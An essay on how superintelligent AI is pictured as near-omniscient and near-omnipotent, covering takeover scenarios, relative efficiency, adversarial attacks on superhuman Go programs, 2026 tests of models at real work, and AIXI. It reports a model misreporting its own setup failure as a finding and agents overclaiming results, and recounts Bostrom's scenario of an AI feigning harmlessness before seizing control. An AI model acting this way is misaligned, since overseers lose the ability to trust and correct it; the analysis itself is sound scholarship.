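# Omniscience, omnipotence and inhuman rationality in scenarios of superintelligent AI

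## What the scenarios say a superintelligence would be like

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than any human, or any large group of experts, at virtually all mental tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers have been describing such machines since the late 1950s, and their descriptions have much in common. The machine knows nearly everything, or can quickly work it out, and it can build nearly anything that physics allows. It does not reason the way people do, and it has no particular regard for anyone unless its makers have taken great care. From these descriptions, some writers conclude that AI will eliminate ageing and disease, and others that it will cause human extinction.

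Most of the scenarios come from two overlapping groups, transhumanists and the rationalist community. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to extend human life and abilities far beyond present limits. The rationalist community, centered on the web forum LessWrong, studies reasoning and the risks of AI. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and helped start the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of the vocabulary in this area comes from Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran a research institute at Oxford for many years.

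Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a typical human at most mental tasks. Superintelligence is a higher bar, but definitions differ on how much higher. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes a superintelligence that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts spending ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) requires less. Its superintelligence must vastly outperform the best individual brains in practically every field, so a machine could meet this definition and still be less capable than a large research institute.

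### How the picture grew

The core idea comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he reasoned that once people had a machine good enough to design a better machine, an "explosion" would follow, ending either in utopia or in "the extermination of the human race". In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His definition only compares the machine with humans, and he did not claim that it would be omniscient or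 omnipotent.

The mathematician and science-fiction novelist Vernor Vinge thought a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and described its arrival as "a point where our models must be discarded". He distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is better in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of a dog's experience. He thought most speculation assumed the weak kind when it should assume the strong. He also used religious language, imagining a universe "filled with benevolent gods" and closing with Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once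 it has passed beyond our comprehension.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045, and that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the date. Kurzweil is more optimistic than the other writers in this tradition because he expects people to merge with the machines.

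Yudkowsky's early work used the strong attributes as assumptions for safe design. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) set out to design an AI that would stay benevolent however capable it became. It argued that AIs might improve "enormously past the human level", and quickly, so a safe design could not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. Yudkowsky called it "conservative" to assume that nobody could constrain such a machine by force, in the sense that an engineer is conservative when designing a bridge for a heavier load than it will probably carry. This assumption was not a forecast, though his forecasts were not modest either. The same document considers a superintelligence acting as the "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system. By 2008 he had also claimed that even Einstein came nowhere near extracting everything his evidence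 contained. Late that year he and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether generally intelligent AIs could improve themselves rapidly. Hanson became one of the best-known critics of the idea.

Bostrom brought these strands into academic philosophy. In 2003 he thought it quite possible that the first superintelligence would have no rival and could "bring about almost any possible outcome". His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, developed this into a more careful argument about advantage. He observed that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas, and that humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. He called a large enough lead a "decisive strategic advantage". If an AI has one, he wrote, "any attempt to stop it will fail". Much of the later argument has been about whether an AI would gain such a lead.

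What would give a machine such a lead? Bostrom named six skills, which he called superpowers. Katja Grace listed them, with their uses for an AI that wants to take control of the world, in *Superintelligence 8*, part of a 2014 reading group on the book:

- Intelligence amplification is skill at making itself smarter. An AI with this one could use it to acquire the rest.
- Strategizing means planning toward distant goals and getting past opposition.
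- Social manipulation means getting people to do what it wants, so as to escape their control or win their support.
- Hacking lets it steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and is another way out of confinement.
- Technology research would yield weapons, surveillance and space transport.
- Economic productivity earns the money to pay for everything else.

Bostrom counted a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that hacks better than any living person, but worse than all the world's security engineers together, would not have the hacking superpower. In the scenario he built from his list of superpowers, researchers make a "seed" AI that learns to improve itself. It acquires whichever superpowers it lacks, pretends to be harmless while it prepares, and then acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset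 to remove opposition.

Bostrom expected intelligence to bring this much power partly because a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity had given humans dominion over other animals. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quoted, replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had brought no such dominion. Bostrom compared the machine to a man beside a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant beside a mouse. His objection weakens the analogy but doesn't address the six skills, and an AI that had those skills would be powerful even if the analogy failed.

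In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for the claim in its title. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024, updated December 2025) states the institute's own position that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". It gives fairly concrete reasons for expecting AI to pass the human level without pausing there. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned the game from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. The human birth canal limited how large a brain evolution could produce, but an engineer can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

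MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Like Good's definition, this is a comparison with humans. Writers often define superintelligence by comparison, then illustrate it with nearly absolute abilities. Yudkowsky calls a strong form of the comparative claim "relative efficiency", which means being so much better than someone that they can neither predict your errors nor find a better move than yours.

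### From smarter to vastly smarter

The scenarios rely on recursive self-improvement to get from an AI slightly better than people at everything to a godlike one. An AI that can do AI research builds a better AI researcher, which does the next round faster or better, and so on. Bostrom models the speed of this process as optimisation power (design effort weighted by its quality) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each further unit of intelligence requires). Once the AI supplies most of the effort itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, at a steady percentage rate. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth can become hyperbolic, meaning that the percentage rate itself keeps rising and intelligence approaches infinity at a finite date. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*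 (2024), an AI in Bostrom's model needs 7.5 months to double its intelligence, but after 17.9 months it is already a thousand times more intelligent than at the start, and the curve goes to infinity at month 18. With steady doubling every two years, the same thousandfold gain would take twenty years.

Thorstad objects that nobody has given good reasons to expect such growth to last. Ideas get harder to find once the easy ones in a field have been found. New American drug approvals per billion dollars of research, for example, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. A single slow step, such as building chip factories, can also delay the whole loop, and exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go and weather prediction. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they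 will then surpass it by several orders of magnitude.

Genewein and colleagues agree that frictions normally bend such curves into an S long before infinity. But they point out that the automation of AI research has only just begun, and that nobody knows where on the curve frictions will start to slow growth. They also estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows roughly tenfold a year. Both sides could be right, since a curve that flattens well above the human level would break the eighteen-month timetable but still produce a superintelligence.

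As of December 2026, AI is superhuman at many tasks without being superintelligent. AI systems have proved that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. They have proposed a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns quantum speed-ups, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch. They have also translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Genewein and colleagues list all of these among the things frontier AI can do at high cost, but they still judge current models not general enough to count as AGI.

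### The four attributes

Near-complete knowledge is the attribute most like omniscience. In the best-known example, from 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he wrote, it would have invented general relativity as a hypothesis, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely. This is a startling claim about how much a mind can infer from very little evidence, but it is weaker than claiming that the mind would know everything.

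Bostrom's 2003 paper gives the standard list of what a superintelligence with near-unlimited power could make and do. He thought it likely that the first superintelligence would quickly develop any technology people could already foresee, "along with many other technologies of which we are as yet clueless". The list includes weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power safely, an end to ageing, the copying of human minds into computers and the revival of people frozen after death. Genewein and colleagues expect AI to go well past the human level, but they do not promise most of these advances. They describe a superintelligence as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list limits that would constrain it.

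The third attribute is a rationality more single-minded and patient than any human servant's. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor. It works out that the surest way to achieve the goal it has is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot, and it does so even though the sponsor would not have wanted this. If it is still too weak to get away with the plan, it behaves well and conceals the plan until nobody can resist. In 2003 Bostrom suggested that artificial minds might easily avoid some human biases but still make mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make".

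Knowledge, power and clear reasoning do not determine what a machine would do with them. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake of forgetting this with a joke, recorded in LessWrong's *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. The scenarios assume that a superintelligence would be indifferent to individual people. In 2001, Yudkowsky described an AI that is asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and converts the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. He presented the story as a sceptic's objection to defining friendliness in a paragraph, and hoped that an AI that fully understood human judgements would avoid this mistake.

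Fifteen years later, in a passage to which the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied, he wrote that an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would feel no hatred for you, but that your body consists of "atoms that it can use to make paperclips". The example relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Muehlhauser and Bostrom concluded in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that people might be in no position to negotiate with such a machine, just as chimpanzees are in no position to negotiate with people.

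## Perfect, or only better than every human

The terms "omniscience" and "omnipotence" come from theology. Philosophers of religion usually call a being omniscient if it knows every truth and believes nothing false, and many include truths about the future. They usually call a being omnipotent if it can bring about anything logically possible, which excludes contradictions such as making a stone too heavy for an all-powerful being to lift. Neither word allows for degrees, so a being that knew every truth except one would not be omniscient.

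By that standard, hardly anyone in this debate claims that a superintelligence would be omniscient or omnipotent. In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) matches the traditional attributes of God with those of an artificial superintelligence, but calls unlimited power "a trait it cannot possess". Even AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that no real computer can run, would start out ignorant and have to learn from what it observed.

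*Superintelligent* (Yudkowsky, 2016) defines a superintelligence as a machine that, in every cognitive domain, is either significantly better than all humans or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. The word "optimal" covers games like tic-tac-toe, where a careful child can already force a draw and a superintelligence could do no better unless it went outside the game and sabotaged its opponent. Yudkowsky presumes that such a machine would not be all-knowing or able to achieve every outcome someone could describe, but he claims it would be "efficient" relative to every human and every group of humans.

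### What "efficient" means

The term "efficient" comes from economics and does not refer here to saving effort. Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob if he cannot predict any way her estimates are wrong, and instrumentally efficient relative to him if he cannot predict any way she is failing to get what she wants. Both definitions come from *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Each applies only to a particular pair of minds in a particular domain.

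Chess illustrates instrumental efficiency clearly. If the former world champion Magnus Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to you, you have probably missed something. Efficiency takes a much bigger gap in skill than winning does. A moderately better player will usually beat you, but will still make blunders that you can recognise. Carlsen is efficient relative to nearly everyone, but not relative to Stockfish, a chess program that can detect his mistakes.

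A share price is the best example of epistemic efficiency. Suppose your uncle buys Nintendo shares because he enjoys its games. The people selling to him already know about the games. Even if only one hedge fund had known, it would have bought shares until the price reflected that knowledge, so your uncle usually has nothing left to gain from his idea. The price may well be too high or too low, but he can't tell which. There are exceptions, and the companion mentions friends of its authors who made money by predicting how COVID lockdowns would affect the market.

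Yudkowsky's third example is the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, which is roughly 10^57. No superintelligence could work out the exact figure. But you shouldn't expect it to guess 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light, since it can think of that as well and adjust for it. In symbols, if X is the true number and M is the machine's estimate, then the machine is epistemically efficient relative to you when

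E[X | M, everything you know] = M.

Once you have heard the machine's estimate, your own best estimate is the same number. As far as you can tell, the machine's errors average out to zero, but any one of them might be enormous, just as an efficient share price can still fall by half the next month.

There is a similar formula for plans. Let U stand for how well the machine's goals are met, and let π₀ be a plan that someone says it will follow. If you can think of another plan π₁ for which

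E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀],

you should doubt that the machine will follow π₀. It might not follow π₁ either, because it may have found something better still. This is a useful test for fiction. In the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI tries to wipe out life on Earth by lifting a city into the sky to drop it, and has the city guarded by robots that the heroes can punch. The companion's authors asked GPT-4o, a chatbot from 2024, whether Ultron had better options, and it promptly listed several. A plan for defeating a superintelligence that relies on it missing what a cinema audience can see is not much of a plan.

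### Finite but possibly very large

Yudkowsky disagrees with people who are reassured that a superintelligence would have limits. A supernova isn't infinitely hot either, he replies, but nobody should walk into one wearing a flame-retardant suit. Some of his critics accept this point. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski saw no reason to think that humans are anywhere near the limit. He said the smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people, or sixty thousand times as smart. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the maximum. The proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are good evidence that humans are not at the maximum in mathematics.

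The supernova shows that a finite thing can be very large, but not how much a large lead in intelligence would help. That varies by task. In tic-tac-toe it doesn't help against a competent opponent. In chess we can measure it in pieces, since Carlsen could start without a rook and still beat most people. Nobody has a comparable measure for fighting a war or running an economy. Where the outcome depends on information that nobody has, a machine could be efficient relative to every human and still be barely more accurate than the best of them.

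### Would a superintelligence be efficient at everything?

There is a short argument that it would. It has two premises:

- Correction: an AI will not knowingly be biased. If it knows that its estimates run low, it will raise them.
- Self-knowledge: a superintelligence is better than any human at predicting the errors that remain in its own estimates. This is one more mental task, and by definition it is better at all of them.

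Suppose a human can predict an error in one of the machine's estimates. The machine can predict it too, by the self-knowledge premise, and would already have removed it, by the correction premise. So the human can't have predicted an error.

The correction premise is plausible for numerical estimates but less so for skills. If I know that I underestimate journey times by ten minutes, I can add ten minutes. But a tennis player may know that her backhand is weak and still have a weak backhand. Similarly, an AI that discovers a weakness in its neural network may not know which of its billions of internal numbers to change. Correction also takes time and computing power, so a sensible agent would leave some biases alone. It would presumably fix them once the stakes were high enough, if it could do so in time.

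The self-knowledge premise could mean that the machine is better than humans at finding its errors on average, or that it finds every error that any human could find. A doctor who catches 99 tumours in a hundred is better than one who catches 90, but the second doctor may still catch the one that the first missed. The argument needs the machine to find every error that a human could. We could build that into the definition of superintelligence, which would make the argument valid, but it would then assume nearly everything it was supposed to prove. We would still need to know whether people could build a machine that meets the definition.

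The comparison with markets doesn't help much. Share prices are hard to beat because thousands of traders compete to profit from each mistake, and each trade helps to remove it. A single mind doesn't contain competing traders unless someone builds them in. Putting many clever people together doesn't produce instrumental efficiency either. Companies employ thousands of them and still make mistakes that outsiders can see, which is why a company's share price sometimes jumps when it fires its chief executive. The outsiders may have known about the mistake for years, but they had no way to profit by correcting it.

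### Superhuman Go programs that people can beat

The board game Go has provided the best experimental test of whether humans can find the mistakes of a system much better than they are. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, by training a second program solely to beat it. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't inspect or change the network's internals. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

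Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. Because one could dismiss these wins as a technicality, the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing prematurely and trained a new attacker.

The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds the group, and KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. Against the patched KataGo, the attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search, and 95.7% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

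The attacker loses even to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. But human experts can learn the attacker's ring strategy and use it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs consistently. So a program can be far better than every human at a game and still make errors that humans can predict and exploit.

KataGo's developer then tried to fix the problem by training the program on positions from such attacks. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added more attack positions in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, which examined 65,536 positions per move. These win rates are lower than the original ones, so the training probably did make attacks harder. But everyone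 involved knew about the ring weakness by then, and that was not enough to remove it, which is a difficulty for the correction premise.

A defender of the efficiency argument has some good replies. KataGo is a narrow program that can't reflect on its own play or learn during a match. A general superintelligence that lost several games in the same way would presumably notice. The original attack also needed a copy of KataGo to practise on, and almost 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. Most people trying to outwit a superintelligence wouldn't have a frozen copy to practise on, although the company that built it would. I think these replies show that Go doesn't refute the claim about superintelligence.

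But the Go results undermine the common assumption that we can't find the mistakes of a system that is far better than us on average.

### General models at real work

Today's general-purpose AI models are not efficient relative to skilled people, even where their test scores are very high. The research group Epoch AI has been testing whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The highest scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026), a person who submitted any of this work would have had it rejected or sent back.

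Some of the errors were easy for a human to spot. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models rather than a fault in its own set-up.

Six newer models took the test in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general capabilities index. Models can also overrate their own results, which is the opposite of what the self-knowledge premise requires. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, though according to the article's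 subtitle, the AI "will claim otherwise".

These are snapshots of systems that are improving quickly. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that Fable 5.2 is still well behind people in some areas, but that the gaps are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. If that continues, fewer and fewer people will be able to spot a model's mistakes, and this will happen in some fields long before others.

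An AI may also become dangerous before it is fully efficient. It might be able to break into a bank or run a laboratory while still having a few weaknesses that experts could exploit, but the people trying to stop it would have to find those weaknesses in time.

### Assuming godlike powers on purpose

Some safety researchers assume literal omniscience and omnipotence to check an AI's design. In the omnipotence test, or "omni test", a designer imagines that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. If the program would then do something catastrophic, the designer treats this as a bug, however unlikely the AI is to gain those powers, because such a program is already disposed to cause harm and lacks only the knowledge or power to do so. Similarly, if NASA engineers learned that a rare alignment of four planets would crash their software and blow up the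 rocket, they would fix the software even if no such alignment were due for a century.

The test can lead programmers to change a design. Suppose they plan to watch an AI for sudden jumps in ability and pause it if they see one. This only works if they can react faster than the AI improves. To pass the test, the AI itself would have to detect the new ability and stop until someone approved its use. Lists of forbidden actions do badly for a similar reason, because a more capable machine may find a harmful action that nobody thought to forbid. A list of permitted kinds of action is safer because it excludes new kinds until a person adds them.

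This is a good reason not to rest a machine's safety on guesses about what it can't do. It isn't a reason to expect an omnipotent machine, just as the NASA example isn't a reason to expect the planets to line up. Failing the test also doesn't prove that a system is dangerous at its actual level of ability. Most people would probably fail. We wouldn't trust many people with unlimited power, but we trust them with ordinary jobs, and we keep locks and courts for when that goes wrong. The test allows such precautions as a second line of defence, including shielding the AI's hardware so that it can't send radio signals.

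In practice, nobody can run an experiment on what a program would do with unlimited power, so the test is better at exposing bad designs than at certifying good ones.

### Is it religion in technical dress?

Many critics think the godlike machine is a religious idea. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books on robotics and AI repeat the promises of a new world and new, purified bodies found in Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied people who describe themselves online as "blessed by the algorithm". Schradle's *In Algorithms We Trust* calls current attitudes to AI a modern form of magical thinking, and Epstein, in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, finds digital deities and threats of damnation in the technology industry.

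Cegłowski made the charge most bluntly when he said that believers in superintelligence imagine building something "functionally identical with God", which gives even committed atheists the comforts of faith. The machine they imagine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and either benevolent or the Devil. He also compared it to the genie of folklore, which grants wishes so literally that people regret them. He argued separately against the idea of superintelligence, but he thought that how the movement looks should count as evidence too. In his example, people in robes come to your door with a seemingly unanswerable argument that a UFO is on its way, and you can weigh that argument against the fact that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

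Kelly argues that the expected takeover rests on five unsupported assumptions, including that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a belief based on them is "more akin to a religious belief". His main objection is that intelligence has many dimensions, and an engineer can't optimise all of them at once. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, but no one would call it smarter than a person. Yudkowsky's definition, however, doesn't need a single scale, because it requires the machine to be better in each domain separately. Fixed resources do force trade-offs, but a larger system can improve on many dimensions together, and a general AI can play chess by running Stockfish. Kelly himself puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero.

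In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the prophecy of superintelligence benefits AI companies by making them look indispensable and drawing attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. He thinks that the rationalists' work "read like medieval theology", brilliant but disconnected from how people were building AI, though he grants that it clarified questions about control. His account of motives fits company executives much better than it fits Yudkowsky and Soares, who want the companies to stop.

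Uyar worries instead that people will treat the machine as infallible and stop thinking for themselves. People don't double-check a pocket calculator, and they might come to trust a superintelligence with a long record of success in the same way on questions of life and death. Relative efficiency doesn't justify that trust, even if you can't find a mistake in the machine's plan, because an instrumentally efficient agent is good at achieving its own goals, which may not be yours. If you are playing chess against Carlsen, for example, the quality of his moves is a reason to worry.

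In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, written for the research project AI Impacts, Wulfsohn (2018) describes being captivated by the idea of a machine that would arrive suddenly and hold complete power over humanity. If asked, Wulfsohn would have put the probability of this scenario well below 50%, but other futures felt much less real. Wulfsohn attributes this partly to a taste for science fiction, some very engaging prose and a tendency to base self-esteem on intelligence. The idea became less captivating once Wulfsohn had to think concretely about other scenarios for research. Wulfsohn still considered the god scenario a real possibility, and had no basis for saying that its appeal had led other people into bad decisions.

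The obvious reply to all these critics is that where an idea comes from doesn't settle whether it is true. People dreamed of flying long before aeroplanes existed, and the dream was no evidence against them. If a superintelligence is impossible or harmless, the reason must lie in computers, physics or human institutions, not in its resemblance to God.

Cegłowski's visitors in robes do illustrate a fair point about evidence, though. If a community of very clever people would produce persuasive arguments for a thrilling conclusion whether or not it was true, then the persuasiveness of those arguments is little evidence for the conclusion. That is a reason to check the premises one by one, but it doesn't show that they are false.

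Believers can answer almost any objection to a god's plan by saying that the god knows better, and people can use relative efficiency in the same way. If someone proposes to beat a superintelligence with an obvious trick, it is reasonable to reply that the machine would have thought of the trick too. But if someone points out that a plan would need information that nobody has, or a device that physics may not allow, "it would find a way" doesn't answer the objection, because efficiency means only that humans can't find a better plan than the machine's, and even the best plan may fail.

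## The ideal reasoner and the limits of computation

Computer scientists have precisely described how a perfect reasoner would behave with unlimited memory and computing time. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published the rule by which it would learn. Marcus Hutter extended the rule in the early 2000s into AIXI, an agent that both predicts and acts, and in 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter used the same mathematics to define a score for intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a later paper by Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, places AIXI at the far end of the scale on which superintelligence lies. The theory also gives a limit on how many mistakes such a reasoner would make.

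### Learning from every hypothesis at once

Suppose you see the digits 0101010101 and have to guess the next one. "Alternate 0 and 1" fits the data and predicts a 0. "Print 0101010101, then print 1 forever" fits equally well and predicts a 1. Most people prefer the first rule because it is simpler, and Solomonoff turned this preference into arithmetic. He treated each hypothesis as a computer program that gives probabilities for the next digit, and measured its simplicity by the program's length. A hypothesis ν starts with the weight

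w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν on some fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a rule that takes twenty more bits to state starts out about a million times less credible. The learner then averages over all the hypotheses:

M(x) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x).

M(x), the probability of seeing the data x, is a weighted sum of the probabilities that all computable hypotheses give to x. Dividing M(x followed by 1) by M(x) gives the probability that the next digit is 1. Hypotheses that gave a low probability to the observed data have less influence on this prediction, and those that ruled it out have none.

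The bound on mistakes is easiest to see in a world without chance. Suppose a 1,000-bit program (125 bytes, about one sentence of text) generates all the data, and the learner always predicts the digit it considers more likely. That program starts with weight 2^(−1000) and never loses any of it, because it is never wrong. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1, and each mistake removes at least half of the remaining total, because at least half belonged to programs that predicted the wrong digit. After 1,001 mistakes, the total would be smaller than the true program's weight alone, which is impossible. So the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long it runs.

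In a world with chance, the bound applies to the gap between the learner's probabilities and the true ones. Let Mₜ be the learner's probability that digit t is a 1, and μₜ the true probability. Then

Σₜ E[(Mₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

The left side is the expected total of the squared gaps over all time. For a world describable in 1,000 bits, the right side is about 347. A gap of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the learner can be off by that much at most 34,700 times on average. Genewein and colleagues describe Solomonoff induction as the most data-efficient predictor, averaged over all computable worlds.

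This is a remarkable guarantee, but it doesn't limit when the errors occur. The rule "alternate until the trillionth digit, then print 1 forever" is short, yet a learner whose data follow it will make a mistake after a trillion digits of perfect prediction. The bound is also relative to someone who knows the true probabilities, and even that person gets half of all fair coin tosses wrong. The 1,000 bits also have to describe the whole process that generates the data. The laws of physics may be short, but a forecast also needs the starting state, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, tiny errors in that state soon become large.

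### From predicting to acting

AIXI adds actions and rewards. Each hypothesis is now a program that takes in the agent's actions and gives back observations, along with a number that says how well the agent is doing. If h is everything that has happened so far, AIXI follows the plan

π* = arg max_π Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V(π, ν, h).

Here a plan π specifies what to do after every possible observation, w(ν | h) is the weight of world ν after the history h, and V is the total future reward expected from following π in that world, up to some fixed time. AIXI calculates the expected reward of every possible plan in every computable world, averages each plan's rewards across the worlds according to how credible each world is, and takes the first step of the best plan. It then observes what happens and repeats the calculation.

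This formula makes AIXI curious without a separate rule for curiosity. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 a day, and a second has a 5% chance of giving 10 every day and otherwise never gives anything. With 100 days left, staying with the first lever yields 100. Trying the second lever once, and keeping to it only if it gives a reward, yields an average of 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 99, or about 144, so AIXI tries it. On the last day, the second lever yields only 0.5 on average, so AIXI chooses the first.

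The Legg-Hutter score uses almost the same expression to grade any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

To score an agent's intelligence, you put it in every computable world, record its expected reward in each (scaled to at most 1 per world), and add up the results, giving simpler worlds more weight. AIXI starts with the plan that maximises this sum, so no agent can score higher. It is the most intelligent agent possible in this sense, but only because the score measures what AIXI maximises. Other agents can still do better in some worlds. A program built for chess would beat a newly started AIXI that had yet to learn the rules, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a specialised algorithm may do better on any particular set of tests.

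### Why nobody can build AIXI

Calculating the weights would require determining which programs ever produce the data AIXI has received. Some programs run for a very long time and then print something, and others run forever and print nothing. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell the two apart, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. So no computer, however large, can compute AIXI.

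Programmers can approximate Solomonoff's predictor by considering only short programs and stopping each one after a while. These approximations improve with more computing power, but simple versions improve very slowly because each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs. Training large language models may be a better approach. They learn to predict the next piece of text, and a large model trained on varied data can be seen as a rough but practical version of Solomonoff's predictor. Genewein and colleagues take this as some support for the idea that present methods could reach superintelligence, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive.

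AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds and a world that contains AIXI isn't computable. An agent built closely on this model might see no harm in dropping an anvil on its own computer, since none of its hypotheses makes its ability to choose actions depend on that computer. AIXI can't consider a world that contains a second AIXI either, since that world isn't computable. A 2025 extension of the theory by Meulemans and colleagues deals with both problems by letting the agent reason about worlds that contain agents like itself. A real AI is computable, so it doesn't face this obstacle, and it could use a crude model of itself to take its possible destruction into account when planning, as people do.

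The choice of reference computer is a more serious problem for the claim that AIXI is optimal. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another, but the two lengths differ by at most the length of an interpreter between the languages. This limits the effect on prediction. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, the bound for our 1,000-bit world rises from 1,000 mistakes to 2,000, which is a lot for a learner with little data but trivial for one with a great deal.

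For an agent that acts, the damage can be permanent. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter described a reference computer on which AIXI starts out almost certain that departing from some fixed, lazy routine would lead to zero reward forever. AIXI therefore never departs from the routine and never discovers its mistake. They also proved that a suitable choice of reference computer can bring the Legg-Hutter score of almost any behaviour close to the maximum or the minimum. Such computers are contrived, but they show that AIXI is optimal only relative to its starting beliefs, and the mathematics doesn't determine which beliefs are right. As a practical remedy, Genewein and colleagues suggest training on as much data from interesting sources as possible, which amounts to learning good starting beliefs from the world.

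### What physics allows

Real machines also have to obey physics. Genewein and colleagues list four physical limits on computing:

- No signal travels faster than light. Light would take about 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth along the surface, so two halves of a planet-wide mind could exchange a question and an answer only about seven times a second.
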